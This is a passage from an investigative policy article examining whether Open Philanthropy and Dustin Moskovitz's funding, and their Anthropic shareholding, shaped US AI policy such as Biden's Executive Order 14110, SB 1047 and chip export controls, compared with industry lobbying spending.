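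The dates and amounts also make profit an unlikely motive. Open Philanthropy gave CSET $55 million for its launch in 2019, two years before Anthropic was founded. Open Philanthropy's known grants to CSET, RAND and the fellowship programme total about $140 million, more than Anthropic raised from all investors in its $124 million round. It would have made little business sense to spend that much on think tanks and fellows to raise the value of a share of that round. The investment did become enormously valuable, but this shows only that a profit motive could have developed later.

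In 2023 Moskovitz publicly promised that any returns from Anthropic would be "entirely redirected back into our philanthropic work". But he and Tuna kept the shares themselves until early 2025, so he had a personal financial interest in AI policy during the period that Politico and Cruz were writing about.

Levine told the New York Times that the couple moved the shares to a nonprofit early in 2025 so that they wouldn't personally profit from selling them. The Washington Examiner reported that the stake had grown to roughly $500 million. Politico had put Moskovitz's fortune at nearly $19 billion in 2023, so the stake was probably only a few percent of what he owned.

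### A charity that owns the shares

The transfer fulfilled most of the promise, because the couple can't spend a charity's money on themselves. But the nonprofit still has more to give away when Anthropic's shares rise. Its grantees may depend on its grants and may also be asked to judge Anthropic. Levine declined to name the nonprofit to the New York Times, so this is hard to check.

Kevin Bass, a critic who says he has audited Anthropic's finances, has made the case most forcefully. In a September 2026 post on X, Bass (2026) wrote that Good Ventures holds the shares, which he said are worth more than $7.7 billion and make up most of its portfolio. If his figure is right, the stake is worth more than the couple had given away through Good Ventures by the time Stanford PACS described their giving. He argues that this money funds some groups that warn about AI and others that evaluate it.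 In his account, as Anthropic grows, the warnings get louder and demand for evaluators rises, which helps Anthropic. He says none of the groups can risk letting the company fail.

The early steps in this loop are plausible, since a richer foundation will probably make more grants and some of its grantees would suffer if its main asset collapsed. But Open Philanthropy was funding AI safety work before Anthropic existed, so its support predates the shares and might well continue without them. Bass also writes that METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, is "on Anthropic's payroll", but even by his own account the money comes from a shareholder, not the company.

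METR told *Transformer* that it takes no money from AI companies, their executives or people it works with directly on major risk decisions, and that it has turned down donations to protect its impartiality (*Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?*). As METR described them, these rules don't clearly rule out money from a foundation that owns shares in an AI company, which is the kind of money Bass is complaining about.

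His theory is hardest to reconcile with what happened when Anthropic went public on 19 November 2026, at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion. That day the New York Times published a statement in which Moskovitz said that Anthropic and its competitors "should slow down and stop racing". A shareholder trying to raise the share price would have said this on another day or not at all.

The Center for AI Safety had received $5.2 million from Open Philanthropy in late 2022. The day before Anthropic's shares began trading, it joined a coalition in signing a public statement against the company. *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (Center for AI Safety, 2026) says Anthropic warns that self-improving AI could escape human control "yet races to build it first". The center also questioned the company's safety branding before the share sale, when doing so could have hurt the price most.

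One grantee's attack doesn't prove that the others are independent. The grant was four years old by then, and the center may have had little to lose. But the break went beyond one organisation. More than 100 people, including a former Anthropic researcher, protested outside Anthropic's offices on the day of the listing. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Steven Adler, who used to work on safety at OpenAI, said many researchers he knows think Anthropic is "the most likely company to get everyone killed". An Anthropic spokesperson replied that the company remained true to its vision of putting safety first and was trying to show that careful companies can also succeed commercially.

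Bass could answer that even attacks like these help Anthropic by making its products sound powerful. That may be true, but then praise and condemnation both count as evidence for his theory, and it's hard to see what would count against it.

Some effective altruists worry that people whose friends or future donors hold Anthropic shares might, perhaps without noticing, go easy on Anthropic, be harsher on OpenAI, or prefer policies that suit Anthropic slightly better. One could look for this bias by comparing how the same evaluator or think tank treats similar conduct at the two companies, ideally before and after the shares became so valuable. No such comparison seems to exist.

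The worry has at least some basis. Transformer found that nearly 30 Anthropic employees registered for an effective altruism conference in San Francisco in February 2026, more than twice as many as from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta's superintelligence lab combined. Karnofsky, who led work on Anthropic's new safety policy, has written that the company's employees "could be a major source of donations" for nonprofits that might review it from outside. The policy requires these reviewers to have no financial interest in Anthropic, but a reviewer who hopes for donations from its staff could meet that requirement and still be reluctant to offend them.

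Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, a group that wants to halt the development of advanced AI, says Coefficient Giving refuses to fund her organisation because the funder serves Anthropic's interests. The funder might instead think a pause is a bad idea or that her group is ineffective. A funder with Anthropic shares could turn her down out of self-interest or on the merits, so outsiders can't easily tell which it was.

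The possible conflict is growing. Coefficient Giving funds Redwood Research, a nonprofit that investigated a breach involving OpenAI's agents. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) describes the next wave of AI safety funding as dependent on AI companies' stock market listings. Many Anthropic employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027. If they then give heavily to AI safety groups, those groups could come to rely much more on the industry's success than they did on Moskovitz's original stake.

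### Fellowships for journalists

Critics have extended the argument from congressional staff to the press. Semafor reported in 2025 that critics of AI were paying for leading newsrooms' coverage of it. The Washington Examiner later promoted an article on tech donors who "fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue". In September 2026 it published *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells* (Crozier, 2026), which makes the broader accusation that Anthropic's allies back organisations warning about the possible harms of AI.

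The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism is a main target of this criticism. Bass says it places "AI Doom" articles in outlets such as Time, Science and the Los Angeles Times. Tarbell says in its donation policy that it takes no corporate contributions from developers of the most advanced AI and currently takes no personal donations from their employees. It publishes *Transformer*, whose main funder is Coefficient Giving.

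That policy excludes funding from companies and employees, which answers the claim that Anthropic pays for the coverage. It doesn't exclude funding from a charity that owns Anthropic shares, so it doesn't answer the claim that the coverage depends on a donor with such a charity. *Transformer* disclosed its funding in its article on Anthropic's donors and included several critics' arguments that money from Anthropic's staff could compromise safety groups. This counts in *Transformer*'s favour, though one article can't show how it treats its funders in general.

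It's also unclear how the coverage would make money for Anthropic. Stories about dangerous AI might lead to rules that hurt its competitors, or make customers think its models are impressive, but they might equally lead to rules that slow Anthropic down, or convince investors that it is reckless. A donor who believes that AI could kill a great many people has a much simpler reason to pay for reporting on the danger.

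### Money and conviction

The evidence suggests that conviction mattered more than profit. Moskovitz funded AI policy work before he could have owned any Anthropic shares, his grantees supported a rule that an Anthropic co-founder opposed, and he called for a slowdown on the day the company went public. Altman had a clearer financial reason to support licensing, although that doesn't show his stated reasons were insincere.

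The Washington Examiner's article on Ben Buchanan comes close to this distinction. It calls his White House post a possible conflict of interest because Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic, which later supported the chip export controls Buchanan had helped design. But it also says donors often choose people who already agree with them. If Buchanan wanted the controls because he feared Chinese competition, Anthropic's later support shows that the company shared his aim, not that he was serving its shareholders.

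The remedy depends on whether the concern is the donors' shares or their beliefs. If it is the shares, the nonprofit could sell them, or at least disclose them and stay out of grants to Anthropic's evaluators. Selling wouldn't change the donors' beliefs about AI, which have probably shaped their grants more than the shares have. A donor who expects no profit may also be harder to deter, because he won't stop when the spending becomes unprofitable.

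David Skaggs's comparison with the pro-Israel lobby didn't depend on profit either. That lobby doesn't campaign to make money for its donors, but he still expected people to want to know who was paying.

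## What can be traced into an order, a bill or a law?

Showing that the donors' money changed policy is harder than documenting a salary or a shareholding, and people who argue about it tend to treat evidence of these financial ties as proof that policy changed.

A staff list or visitor log can prove that people had access, as reporting in 2023 did for Horizon's fellows, but it can't prove that they used it.

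Comparing a proposal with the finished text gives slightly better evidence of influence, depending on how surprising the match is. An odd number or a drafting mistake that appears in both would suggest copying, but a common phrase like "mitigate risks" would not. Even a surprising match can't show who copied whom, or whether both took the idea from somebody else.

Showing that an outsider took part in the drafting requires the emails and drafts, or testimony from people who were there. Those witnesses have reasons to slant their accounts. Senators' offices like to play down outside help, while fellows seeking jobs and nonprofits seeking grants like to play it up. An account that both sides accept is much more credible than one from either side alone.

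Even proof that an outsider drafted a clause doesn't show that the outsider changed policy, because staff may have written the same clause anyway. The best evidence would be successive drafts from before and after the outsider's contribution, plus some reason to think nobody else would have suggested the same thing. Without that evidence, one can look for a comparison, such as a senator who reached the same position without a fellow, or a later government with different advisers. Some influence can't be traced from the bill at all, such as when a fellow talks a senator out of including a clause.

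### RAND and Biden's order

The best-documented case is Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023. Among other things, it required developers of the largest AI models to report to the government. In mid-December, Bordelon reported that staff at RAND, by then a large recipient of Open Philanthropy's money, had shaped parts of the order.

Bordelon had also obtained a recording of a meeting at which RAND employees raised concerns about the organisation's AI work. Some feared that RAND had become a vehicle for putting effective altruist ideas into policy, according to Schreckinger. The recording is good evidence that people inside RAND were worried, but weaker evidence about the order, since the employees who objected may not have known what RAND had sent to the White House.

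Senator Cruz raised the matter with RAND's chief executive, Jason Matheny, in a letter of 13 September 2024 released by the Senate Commerce Committee (2024). Citing Politico, he wrote that Matheny had acknowledged RAND's help with the order days before Biden signed it. He added that Jeff Alstott and some colleagues at RAND had given the White House "substantial" written drafts, mainly for Section 4, on safety and security. Cruz wrote that a RAND spokesperson had described the work as initial recommendations for some provisions.

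RAND gave a fuller answer a year later in Fox News' *Meet the ex-Biden appointee who could be major force*. A spokesperson said Matheny had "no role" in crafting the order, but that RAND's researchers had provided "technical expertise and analysis" at policymakers' request.

These accounts are easier to reconcile than Cruz suggested. Matheny could have known about the work and told his staff about it without doing any of it. A draft could also be both "substantial" and "initial" if, for example, RAND sent twenty pages early on and officials then revised them. RAND admits that it took part, but the public evidence doesn't show how much of its text officials kept.

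Later accounts left out this uncertainty. The Daily Beast's *The AI Doomers Have Infiltrated Washington* described the order as "heavily shaped" by RAND. Fox News said the order mirrored many effective altruist goals, citing a line that said people must mitigate AI's "substantial risks" to gain its benefits. A similar line could appear in almost any government document on almost any technology.

Fox did find better evidence of intentions. In 2017, when Matheny worked for a US intelligence research agency, he told an effective altruism forum that government jobs offered "low-hanging fruit" and that people in "fairly junior positions" could have great influence. His remarks are candid evidence of a plan to affect policy from the inside, but they can't show whether the plan worked six years later.

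### Alstott's six recommendations

Cruz wrote that the order captures "all six" of the policy recommendations that Alstott, a senior RAND official, had made to Congress. The recommendations are in *Preparing the Federal Response to Advanced Technologies* (Alstott, 2023), his testimony to a Senate subcommittee on 19 September, six weeks before Biden signed the order. Cruz's claim is easy to check against the order's text (Federal Register, 2023).

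Several of the recommendations have more than one part, so the table compares each part with Section 4 of the order, the section Cruz singled out.

| Alstott's recommendation | Section 4 of the order | Match |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Owners of very large computing clusters must report them | They must report each cluster's existence, location and power | Exact |
| 1. Those clusters must have adequate cybersecurity | No such duty on cluster owners | Missing |
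| 1. Clusters must check the identity of anyone running a very large computation | Planned rules for US cloud companies, covering foreign customers only | Partial |
| 2. Developers must protect powerful models from theft and leaks | Developers must report what protection they have | Partial |
| 2. The duty could start at models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | Reporting starts at more than 10²⁶ operations | Exact |
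| 3. Independent assessors test models before, during and after training | Developers report the results of safety tests, following government guidance | Partial |
| 3. Unsafe models could be held back until fixed | No power to hold back a model | Missing |
| 4. A legal safe harbour for sharing safety problems | None | Missing |
| 5. Sellers of gene synthesis services and machines must check who their customers are | A framework to encourage customer screening by providers | Partial |
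| 6. Sellers must screen genetic material above a set length, such as 50 base pairs, for dangerous sequences | A framework to encourage screening, with no length given; federally funded researchers must buy from sellers that follow it | Partial |

Cruz was wrong about "all six". The fourth recommendation is absent from Section 4. The closest provision there is an advisory board on AI in critical infrastructure, which offers companies no legal protection for what they disclose. Of the ten parts, two match exactly, five match partly and three are missing.

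In nearly all the partial matches, Alstott wanted to require companies to take action, while the order mostly required them to tell the government what they were doing. His third recommendation, which was the closest to licensing and which he compared to the Federal Aviation Administration's review of rocket launches, was weakened the most. Section 4 told the Department of Homeland Security to study and recommend possible rules on training, releasing and using models that might help people build weapons, but it gave no one the power to stop a dangerous model.

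The order's duty to report clusters also matches Alstott's proposal less closely than it seems to, because the proposal would have covered much smaller clusters. Alstott's example was a cluster of more than 10,000 advanced chips. The order's temporary threshold was a theoretical capacity of 10²⁰ operations per second. Nvidia's H100, the leading AI chip of 2023, performs roughly 10¹⁵ operations per second at the precision then usual for training. A cluster would therefore have needed about 100,000 H100s to reach the threshold, or perhaps 25,000 counting the chip's fastest low-precision mode.

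The best remaining candidate for a traceable detail is the figure 10²⁶. It refers to the total number of calculations used to train a model, and Alstott described it as several times more than anyone had yet used. A different number was possible, since the European Union's AI Act uses 10²⁵ for its strictest class of models.

But people who set such thresholds prefer powers of ten, and only a few are sensible. Suppose that officials working without RAND would have been equally likely to pick any of four, giving them a one in four chance of choosing 10²⁶ anyway. If RAND's advice would certainly have led them to that number, the match multiplies the odds that RAND influenced the choice, rather than matching it by coincidence, by four. That is evidence but not proof, and a critic who started at even odds would end up 80 percent sure of RAND's influence.

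The match also doesn't show whether RAND gave the number to the White House or got it from there. If RAND's researchers were already exchanging drafts with the White House by September, Alstott might have told Congress a figure he had heard from officials. The order also contains a much lower threshold of 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological data. That threshold isn't among Alstott's recommendations, although biological weapons were one of his main concerns, so either RAND suggested it privately or somebody else was working on the same problem.

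### Who else could have written it

Several of the matching provisions have precedents that did not come from RAND. The rules on foreign cloud customers built on Executive Order 13984, which President Trump signed on 19 January 2021, the day before he left office. That order dealt with foreign hackers who rent American computers. The gene synthesis framework was supposed to incorporate existing government guidance.

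The requirement to report safety tests has a more recent source. In July 2023, companies including Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI promised the White House that they would share information about their models. The order used the Defense Production Act to make this binding for the most powerful models (Fortune, 2023). Ben Buchanan, by then Biden's special adviser on AI, said in an interview on Audioboom that the administration had built on the July commitments with the order, and that the Biden team was interested in AI before ChatGPT came out (Washington AI Network, 2024).

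Buchanan isn't a neutral witness, since he came from a think tank that Open Philanthropy funded. But people well above him were also interested in AI. Biden's cabinet and his science advisory council each discussed it at two meetings, and Biden spent 70 minutes with aides on the final text in a meeting scheduled for 30, according to Fortune (2023). Bruce Reed, his deputy chief of staff, said that Biden was "as impressed and alarmed as anyone". Good Morning America reported that Barack Obama spoke to AI companies, advocacy groups and academics to inform the administration's approach.

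Other outsiders besides RAND could recognise their own advice in the order. A speaker in Booz Allen's *Navigating the Age of Principled AI* said that nobody had asked what to put in it, but that parts of it "read like transcripts of calls we've had with the White House". Data & Society's *Decoding the AI Executive Order* (2023) welcomed the order's heavy use of the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, a White House document on discrimination, privacy and other harms to the public. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, one of the movement's sharpest critics, co-wrote that blueprint, so he too could claim credit for the order if similarity were enough to show influence.

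Officials who needed a technical draft quickly might also well have called RAND because former colleagues worked there, whoever was paying for its research. Jason Matheny had led White House policy on technology and national security until he took over RAND in July 2022, according to U.S. Congress' *Jason Matheny Biography* (2023). Alstott had worked at the National Security Council and the Office of Science and Technology Policy. Bordelon himself told Schreckinger that such moves from the White House to a think tank weren't necessarily unusual. He was more concerned about the men's links to an ideological movement.

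The money may still have mattered. Someone at RAND had to have the time and knowledge to help when asked, and Open Philanthropy had just paid for a large expansion of RAND's work on AI risk. A grant can change policy without changing anyone's opinion, by ensuring that one group of experts is available when a government needs help while another is busy elsewhere. Whether that happened here depends on who worked on the drafts and who paid for their time, neither of which is public.

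RAND probably affected some details of Section 4, possibly including the 10²⁶ threshold. The evidence that Section 4 would not have existed without RAND is much weaker. The administration already had the companies' promises, a legal tool to make them binding, and a president who wanted to act.

### What Cruz got wrong, and what he asked for

Cruz's letter has mistakes besides the count of recommendations. He called Open Philanthropy "the charitable arm of these AI companies", meaning Anthropic and OpenAI. Neither company owns or funds it. Its main donors held shares in Anthropic, and it once made a grant to OpenAI. He also told Matheny, who had left Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust nine months earlier, that he was one of its five members.

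Some of his description of the order is wrong too. He wrote that it let officials monitor "all companies" that were developing or even considering an AI model, but the reporting rules covered only models and clusters above the thresholds. He also presented Section 4 as a plan to control speech. That section provided for guidance on detecting and labelling AI-made content and for labels on the government's own material, but it gave no agency the power to take down what people post.

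Senator Cruz's questions were more useful than his accusations. Benton Institute's *Sen Cruz Sounds Alarm Over Industry Role* lists his five requests: a detailed account of RAND's part in the order, the names of the staff involved, RAND's federal grants and contracts on AI or misinformation, a list of its meetings with federal employees between June and November 2023, and everything it had given the government since Biden took office. The last two would have produced most of the missing evidence, because anyone could then have compared RAND's drafts with the order.

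Cruz gave RAND until 27 September 2024 to reply. RAND doesn't appear to have published a response, though it may have answered privately. The public can't request presidential records until five years after a president leaves office, so the Biden White House's own copies will stay closed until January 2030. The law allows some confidential advice to be withheld for longer.

### The order's end and return

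The reporting rules took effect. Raul and Mushka's *The US Plans to Lead the Way on Global AI Policy* noted in early 2024 that developers of the most powerful systems already had to report to the Commerce Department, and that the White House said agencies had met every 90-day deadline. It also noted that some people in Congress and industry were campaigning to overturn the order. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office.

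Goldman (2026) reported in *Trump's AI policy team came into office opposing everything Biden did* that by May 2026 the Trump administration was close to adopting many of the policies it had opposed. In June, Trump signed Executive Order 14409. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, the order expanded voluntary government oversight of advanced models but did not introduce formal licensing, and some of its tasks resemble those in Biden's order.

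In practice, the government went further than the text, using export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models for several weeks. In *The Many Open Questions*, Conner (2026) called the result a de facto licensing system and pointed out that the administration had not released the framework behind it. The White House still says it would rather work with companies than regulate them. The vice president made that case in September, when the administration announced a further order and an accord with industry (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*).

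This is about as close as we can get to a test of what would have happened without the philanthropic funding. Senior people in Trump's administration openly despise effective altruism and could hardly have adopted these policies to please Moskovitz. Fear of new models seems to have been enough to prompt them. This suggests that some government would eventually have wanted to inspect advanced AI, whoever had written Section 4.

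But models in 2026 were far more capable than those of 2023, so the comparison can't show that Biden would have acted in October 2023 without RAND. Outside advice may have brought the rules forward by a couple of years. The comparison is also imperfect because Trump's officials inherited Biden's AI Safety Institute, which had survived under a new name with staff who knew how to test models.

### Other measures, from stronger to weaker evidence

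The table below ranks the main cases by how strong the evidence is that someone linked to Open Philanthropy's grants took part. Ranking them by how much difference those people made would produce a different order.

| Measure | Person or group | Best evidence of a part in it | What became of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, a California bill on AI safety | The lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety | It was a public co-sponsor | Governor Newsom vetoed it in September 2024 |
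| Controls on chip exports to China | Ben Buchanan, previously at CSET | He worked on them as a White House official | Took effect in October 2022; Trump later dropped a wider rule |
| Executive Order 14110 | Alstott and others at RAND | RAND confirms that it gave advice | Trump revoked it in January 2025 |
| CHIPS and Science Act | A Horizon fellow at the Senate Commerce Committee | An aide said the fellow worked on related policy | Law since August 2022 |
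| Alstott's licensing proposal | Alstott | His own email about whom he had sent it to | No bill is known to have used it |
| GAIN AI Act | A Horizon fellow in Senator Banks's office | The fellow's presence | The Senate added it to a defence bill in 2025, but the final version left it out |
| Blumenthal–Hawley licensing framework | A Horizon fellow in Blumenthal's office | The fellow's presence | It has not become law |

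State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in the California legislature in February 2024. Outside groups can sponsor bills in California, which usually means that they proposed the bill or helped to write it, and the legislature's public papers name them. One of SB 1047's co-sponsors was the Center for AI Safety Action Fund. The fund is a separate organisation from the Center for AI Safety, which had received the $5.2 million from Open Philanthropy.

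The bill covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost of more than $100 million. It would have required their developers to write and follow safety plans and to be able to shut a model down. The state could have sued developers over catastrophic harm. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill. Anthropic asked for changes, got some of them, and then told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Both houses passed it in August.

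Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September. In his veto message, he objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, when smaller ones might be just as dangerous in the wrong setting. A year later, he signed SB 53, a milder law by Wiener that requires large developers to publish their safety policies and report serious incidents. It also uses the 10²⁶ threshold made famous by the federal order, which is no longer in force.

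The bill may not have depended on the action fund. Wiener represents San Francisco, where many AI researchers live, and he had published an outline of a similar bill in September 2023. He might have found other sponsors, though perhaps not ones with the same technical knowledge. In any case, this was ordinary lobbying by a group that said what it wanted. It fits poorly with a charge of hidden influence through fellows and think tanks, even though the group had links to some of the same funders.

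### Chip exports

The export controls are the best candidate for a policy that individuals changed. In October 2022, the Commerce Department restricted sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. Semafor called Buchanan "one of the key architects" of these restrictions, according to the Washington Examiner. The introduction to ChinaTalk's *Ben Buchanan on AI* credits a small White House team with acting before the rest of the world understood what was coming.

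If that's right, the number of people involved matters. Hundreds of officials and outsiders had a hand in the 2023 order, so removing any one of them might have changed very little. With a small team that acted early, losing one or two people could have delayed the controls or made them narrower. But an interviewer introducing a guest may overstate how far-sighted the guest was. Washington was also already moving towards such controls. Trump's first administration had restricted sales to the Chinese company Huawei and pressed the Netherlands to stop selling China its most advanced chipmaking machines.

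The link from Buchanan to Open Philanthropy is less direct. He told ChinaTalk's *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber* that he started exploring AI in 2014 and 2015 because he found it intriguing. That was several years before Open Philanthropy paid to launch CSET, so his interest didn't come from the funder. Open Philanthropy may have given him a good place to develop that interest, and a boss, Matheny, who later brought him into the White House. A critic could fairly say that the money helped assemble the team, but the claim that it produced the controls assumes that Buchanan would otherwise have stayed out of government or wanted something different.

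In May 2025, Trump's administration rescinded a rule from Biden's last days in office that limited chip sales to most of the world. The 2022 controls on China remained in the regulations, although the administration later permitted some sales that they had blocked. The Examiner writes that the administration "rescinded the rule restricting chip exports", which makes it sound as if no restrictions were left.

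### Proposals and fellows

Alstott's licensing proposal is the measure with the least sign of success, although his efforts to promote it from spring 2023 are well documented. The draft he sent to congressional staff that April doesn't appear to be public, so outsiders can't compare it with later bills. In his Senate testimony five months later, he didn't mention licences by name, but the power he described to hold back unsafe models would have had much the same effect. That power was one of the parts the order left out.

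He may have had more effect on how senators felt. After the September hearing, Mitt Romney, a Republican from Utah, said that testimony from Alstott and others had "underscored the fright that exists in my soul", according to *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*. "Underscored" suggests that Romney was already frightened. Still, a worried senator is more likely to back a bill, and comparing texts would never reveal this kind of influence.

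The Blumenthal–Hawley framework comes last, though it has attracted some of the most suspicion. In September 2023 the two senators proposed that an independent body issue licences and that AI companies be barred from using Section 230, the law that protects websites from lawsuits over what their users post. Hawley and Blumenthal had been fighting technology companies over that law for years, and it has little to do with catastrophic risk, so at least that part of the framework seems to be their own idea.

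The licensing part also has an obvious source. Sam Altman had recommended licences in May 2023, at a hearing that Blumenthal chaired and where Hawley was the senior Republican. Both senators could therefore have got the idea without a fellow's help, though this will not reassure anyone worried about OpenAI's influence. In September 2025 the two senators introduced a different bill, which would make developers submit their most advanced systems to government testing before release.

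Horizon's profiles include fellows' own claims about their work, such as "supporting export controls" in one that the Examiner quoted. That phrase could describe drafting a rule or booking a room for a briefing. A profile would be useful as evidence only if it named the bill and the section, and the host office confirmed the claim.

The CHIPS and Science Act is the only enacted law that appears in a host's own account of a fellow's work. The Senate Commerce Committee's aide mentioned it to Bordelon. Biden signed the act in August 2022, when the first fellows had been in their offices for a few months at most, and Congress had been arguing over versions of it since the year before. The fellow may have helped with the last stages, or with overseeing how agencies spent the money afterwards, but the aide didn't say which.

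## How does the money compare with industry's?

Open Philanthropy's defenders often answer the charge by saying that AI companies spend far more on influence. That is clearly true of registered lobbying. It is harder to say for staff in Congress, partly because companies and philanthropists have paid for fellows in the same offices. The claim looks doubtful for the 2026 elections because, according to federal filings, groups that wanted stricter AI rules spent more on races for Congress than groups that wanted lighter ones.

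### Lobbying

Public Citizen, a consumer group that campaigns for stricter AI rules, searches federal lobbying reports for mentions of AI, data centres and self-driving vehicles. Tanglis and O'Grady (2026), in *Generative Influence*, counted 3,570 people who lobbied on at least one of these subjects in 2025, about a quarter of all federal lobbyists. Three years earlier there were 1,332. The number of organisations they worked for grew from just over 300 to more than 1,000.

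Many lobbyists have several clients, so Tanglis and O'Grady also counted each pairing of a lobbyist with a client, and found 6,110 in 2025. Companies and their trade groups made up 82 percent, led by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce with 91 lobbyists and Microsoft with 63. Unions, universities, advocacy groups and other non-corporate clients made up the remaining 18 percent. The corporate share was similar in 2023, at 85 percent, according to Public Citizen's *Artificial Intelligence Lobbyists Descend on Washington DC*, which used slightly different search terms.

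A lobbyist who mentioned AI once in a report mostly about taxes counts the same here as one who worked only on AI. Some of the growth may also be relabelling. Adam Kovacevich, who runs a tech lobbying group, said in Bloomberg Government's *AI Lobbying Soars in Washington, Among Big Firms and Upstarts* that anyone who used to lobby on tech policy had "probably rebranded" as an AI lobbyist.

Corporate lobbyists don't all want what AI companies want. The Recording Industry Association of America, which paid outside lobbyists more than $1 million in 2025, wants to stop the federal government from weakening the copyright protections that musicians rely on when they sue AI companies. The American Society of Composers, Authors, and Publishers paid outside lobbyists more than Anthropic did, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead*.

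Meta spent about $26 million on federal lobbying in 2025 and Google $16.5 million, while OpenAI and Anthropic together spent $6 million, Transformer reported. The table below adds Bloomberg's totals for 2025, as cited in *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying* (2026), and figures from Issue One, a group that wants to curb tech money in politics. Issue One's figures for 2025 come from Raw Story, those for the first quarter of 2026 from the Tech Oversight Project (2026), and those for the second quarter from Issue One's *Lobbying disclosures reveal Big Tech spends more than $226,000 per day* (2026).

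| Company | 2025 | January–March 2026 | April–June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | $26.3 million | $7.1 million | Nearly $6 million |
| Alphabet (Google) | $13.1 million or $16.6 million | $4.1 million | $5.3 million |
| Microsoft | $9.4 million or $10.1 million | $2.6 million | About $3 million |
| Nvidia | $4.9 million | $1.3 million | $1.25 million |
| Anthropic | $6 million together with OpenAI | $1.6 million | $1.97 million |
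| OpenAI | See Anthropic | $1 million | $1.2 million |

Where there are two figures for 2025, the lower is Bloomberg's and the higher is Issue One's. The figures for Alphabet differ by more than 25%, presumably because the two organizations counted different subsidiaries or filings.

Lobbying spending kept rising at the AI developers. Meta spent another $5.9 million in the third quarter of 2026, the most of any large technology company, according to Gold's *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026). POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026) puts the combined spending of OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia at about $7.5 million, 23 percent more than in the second quarter. That implies about $6.1 million in the second quarter, but Issue One's figures for the three companies add up to $4.4 million. POGO must be counting something that Issue One leaves out, so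 the two sets of figures shouldn't go in one table.

The big companies' totals cover everything they lobby on. Axios' *Meta tops spending again as AI lobbying heats up* (2025) lists content moderation, digital taxes, trade, privacy and online safety alongside AI. Nobody outside Meta knows how much of the $26 million was about AI, because lobbying reports don't have to split the money by issue. Almost all of OpenAI's and Anthropic's lobbying must be about AI, but the two companies don't always want the same rules. Anthropic spent more in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025, and Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026) names AI safety standards and export controls among the issues it lobbied on. Open Philanthropy's grantees have taken up both causes, so some of the industry's lobbying may have helped them.

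### Grants are not lobbying fees

A lobbying fee pays somebody to press a client's case with officials. Most of Open Philanthropy's policy money paid for research at think tanks, and many of the researchers may never have spoken to a senator. But some did much more than publish. Jeff Alstott of RAND, for example, sent his licensing proposal to congressional staff. Any single ratio of industry money to philanthropic money therefore depends on how much of the research one counts as influence.

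Bloomberg Government found that lobbying firms had earned almost $420 million from AI-related work since 2019, including almost $130 million in 2025. That leaves about $290 million for 2019 to 2024. Over those same years, Open Philanthropy's known grants to CSET, RAND and Horizon totaled about $140 million.

A critic might count every dollar of those grants but only a quarter (an invented figure) of the lobbying fees, since a firm's report often lists several issues besides AI. A defender might count the fees in full but only the grant money for the fellowship and Horizon, on the grounds that researchers aren't lobbyists.

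| | Critic's assumptions | Defender's assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Lobbying fees, 2019–2024 | $72.5 million | $290 million |
| Open Philanthropy's grants, 2019–2024 | $140 million | $14.8 million |
| Result | Philanthropy spent almost twice as much | Industry spent almost 20 times as much |

The ratio moves by a factor of nearly 40, and neither set of assumptions is absurd.

Both columns also treat every client of the lobbying firms as industry, although universities and unions hire such firms too. A bigger problem is that they leave out companies' in-house lobbyists. According to OpenSecrets figures cited by Public Citizen, organisations that lobbied on AI in 2023 spent $957 million on lobbying on all subjects that year. If even 5 percent of that concerned AI, they spent about $48 million on AI lobbying, compared with the $26 million that Open Philanthropy gave RAND in 2023. The $140 million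 figure for philanthropy leaves out the Center for a New American Security and every donor other than Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures.

Companies also pay for advice, public relations and research that don't appear in lobbying reports. Bloomberg Government gives the example of TurbineOne, a defence AI company that pays a lobbying firm for help with its message. The firm isn't registered to lobby for TurbineOne, so the fees stay private. A fair comparison for Open Philanthropy's think tank grants would be the companies' own gifts to think tanks, but lobbying reports don't show those either.

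Registered lobbying is easier to compare. The Center for AI Policy and the Center for AI Safety each spent close to $100,000 on it in the last quarter of 2023, when they had just started. In the spring of 2026 Meta was spending about $66,000 a day, so it spent as much in roughly three days as the two groups together had in that quarter. Even allowing for Meta's lobbying on other issues, industry spends far more on direct contact with officials. But Open Philanthropy may well have spent more than industry on published research on catastrophic AI risk, which would explain why sceptics at think tanks and AI safety lobbyists on Capitol Hill both felt outnumbered.

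### Fellows with company money

In October 2023, the month of Politico's first article on Horizon, six more AI fellows started work in the Senate. The American Association for the Advancement of Science had chosen them for a special "rapid response" group. That December, Bordelon (2023) reported in *Key Congress Staffers in AI Debate Are Funded by Tech Giants* that Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia supplied about 35 percent of the group's funding. Foundations, nonprofits and individual donors supplied the rest.

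The fellows went to the Senate Banking Committee and to Senators Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds, Ron Wyden, Bill Cassidy and Mark Kelly. Heinrich and Rounds already had Horizon fellows. Horizon also helped pay for the new group with $150,000 that Zwetsloot called "leftover general funds". Almost all of Horizon's money until then had come from Open Philanthropy, so some of Open Philanthropy's money probably helped pay for the group alongside Google's.

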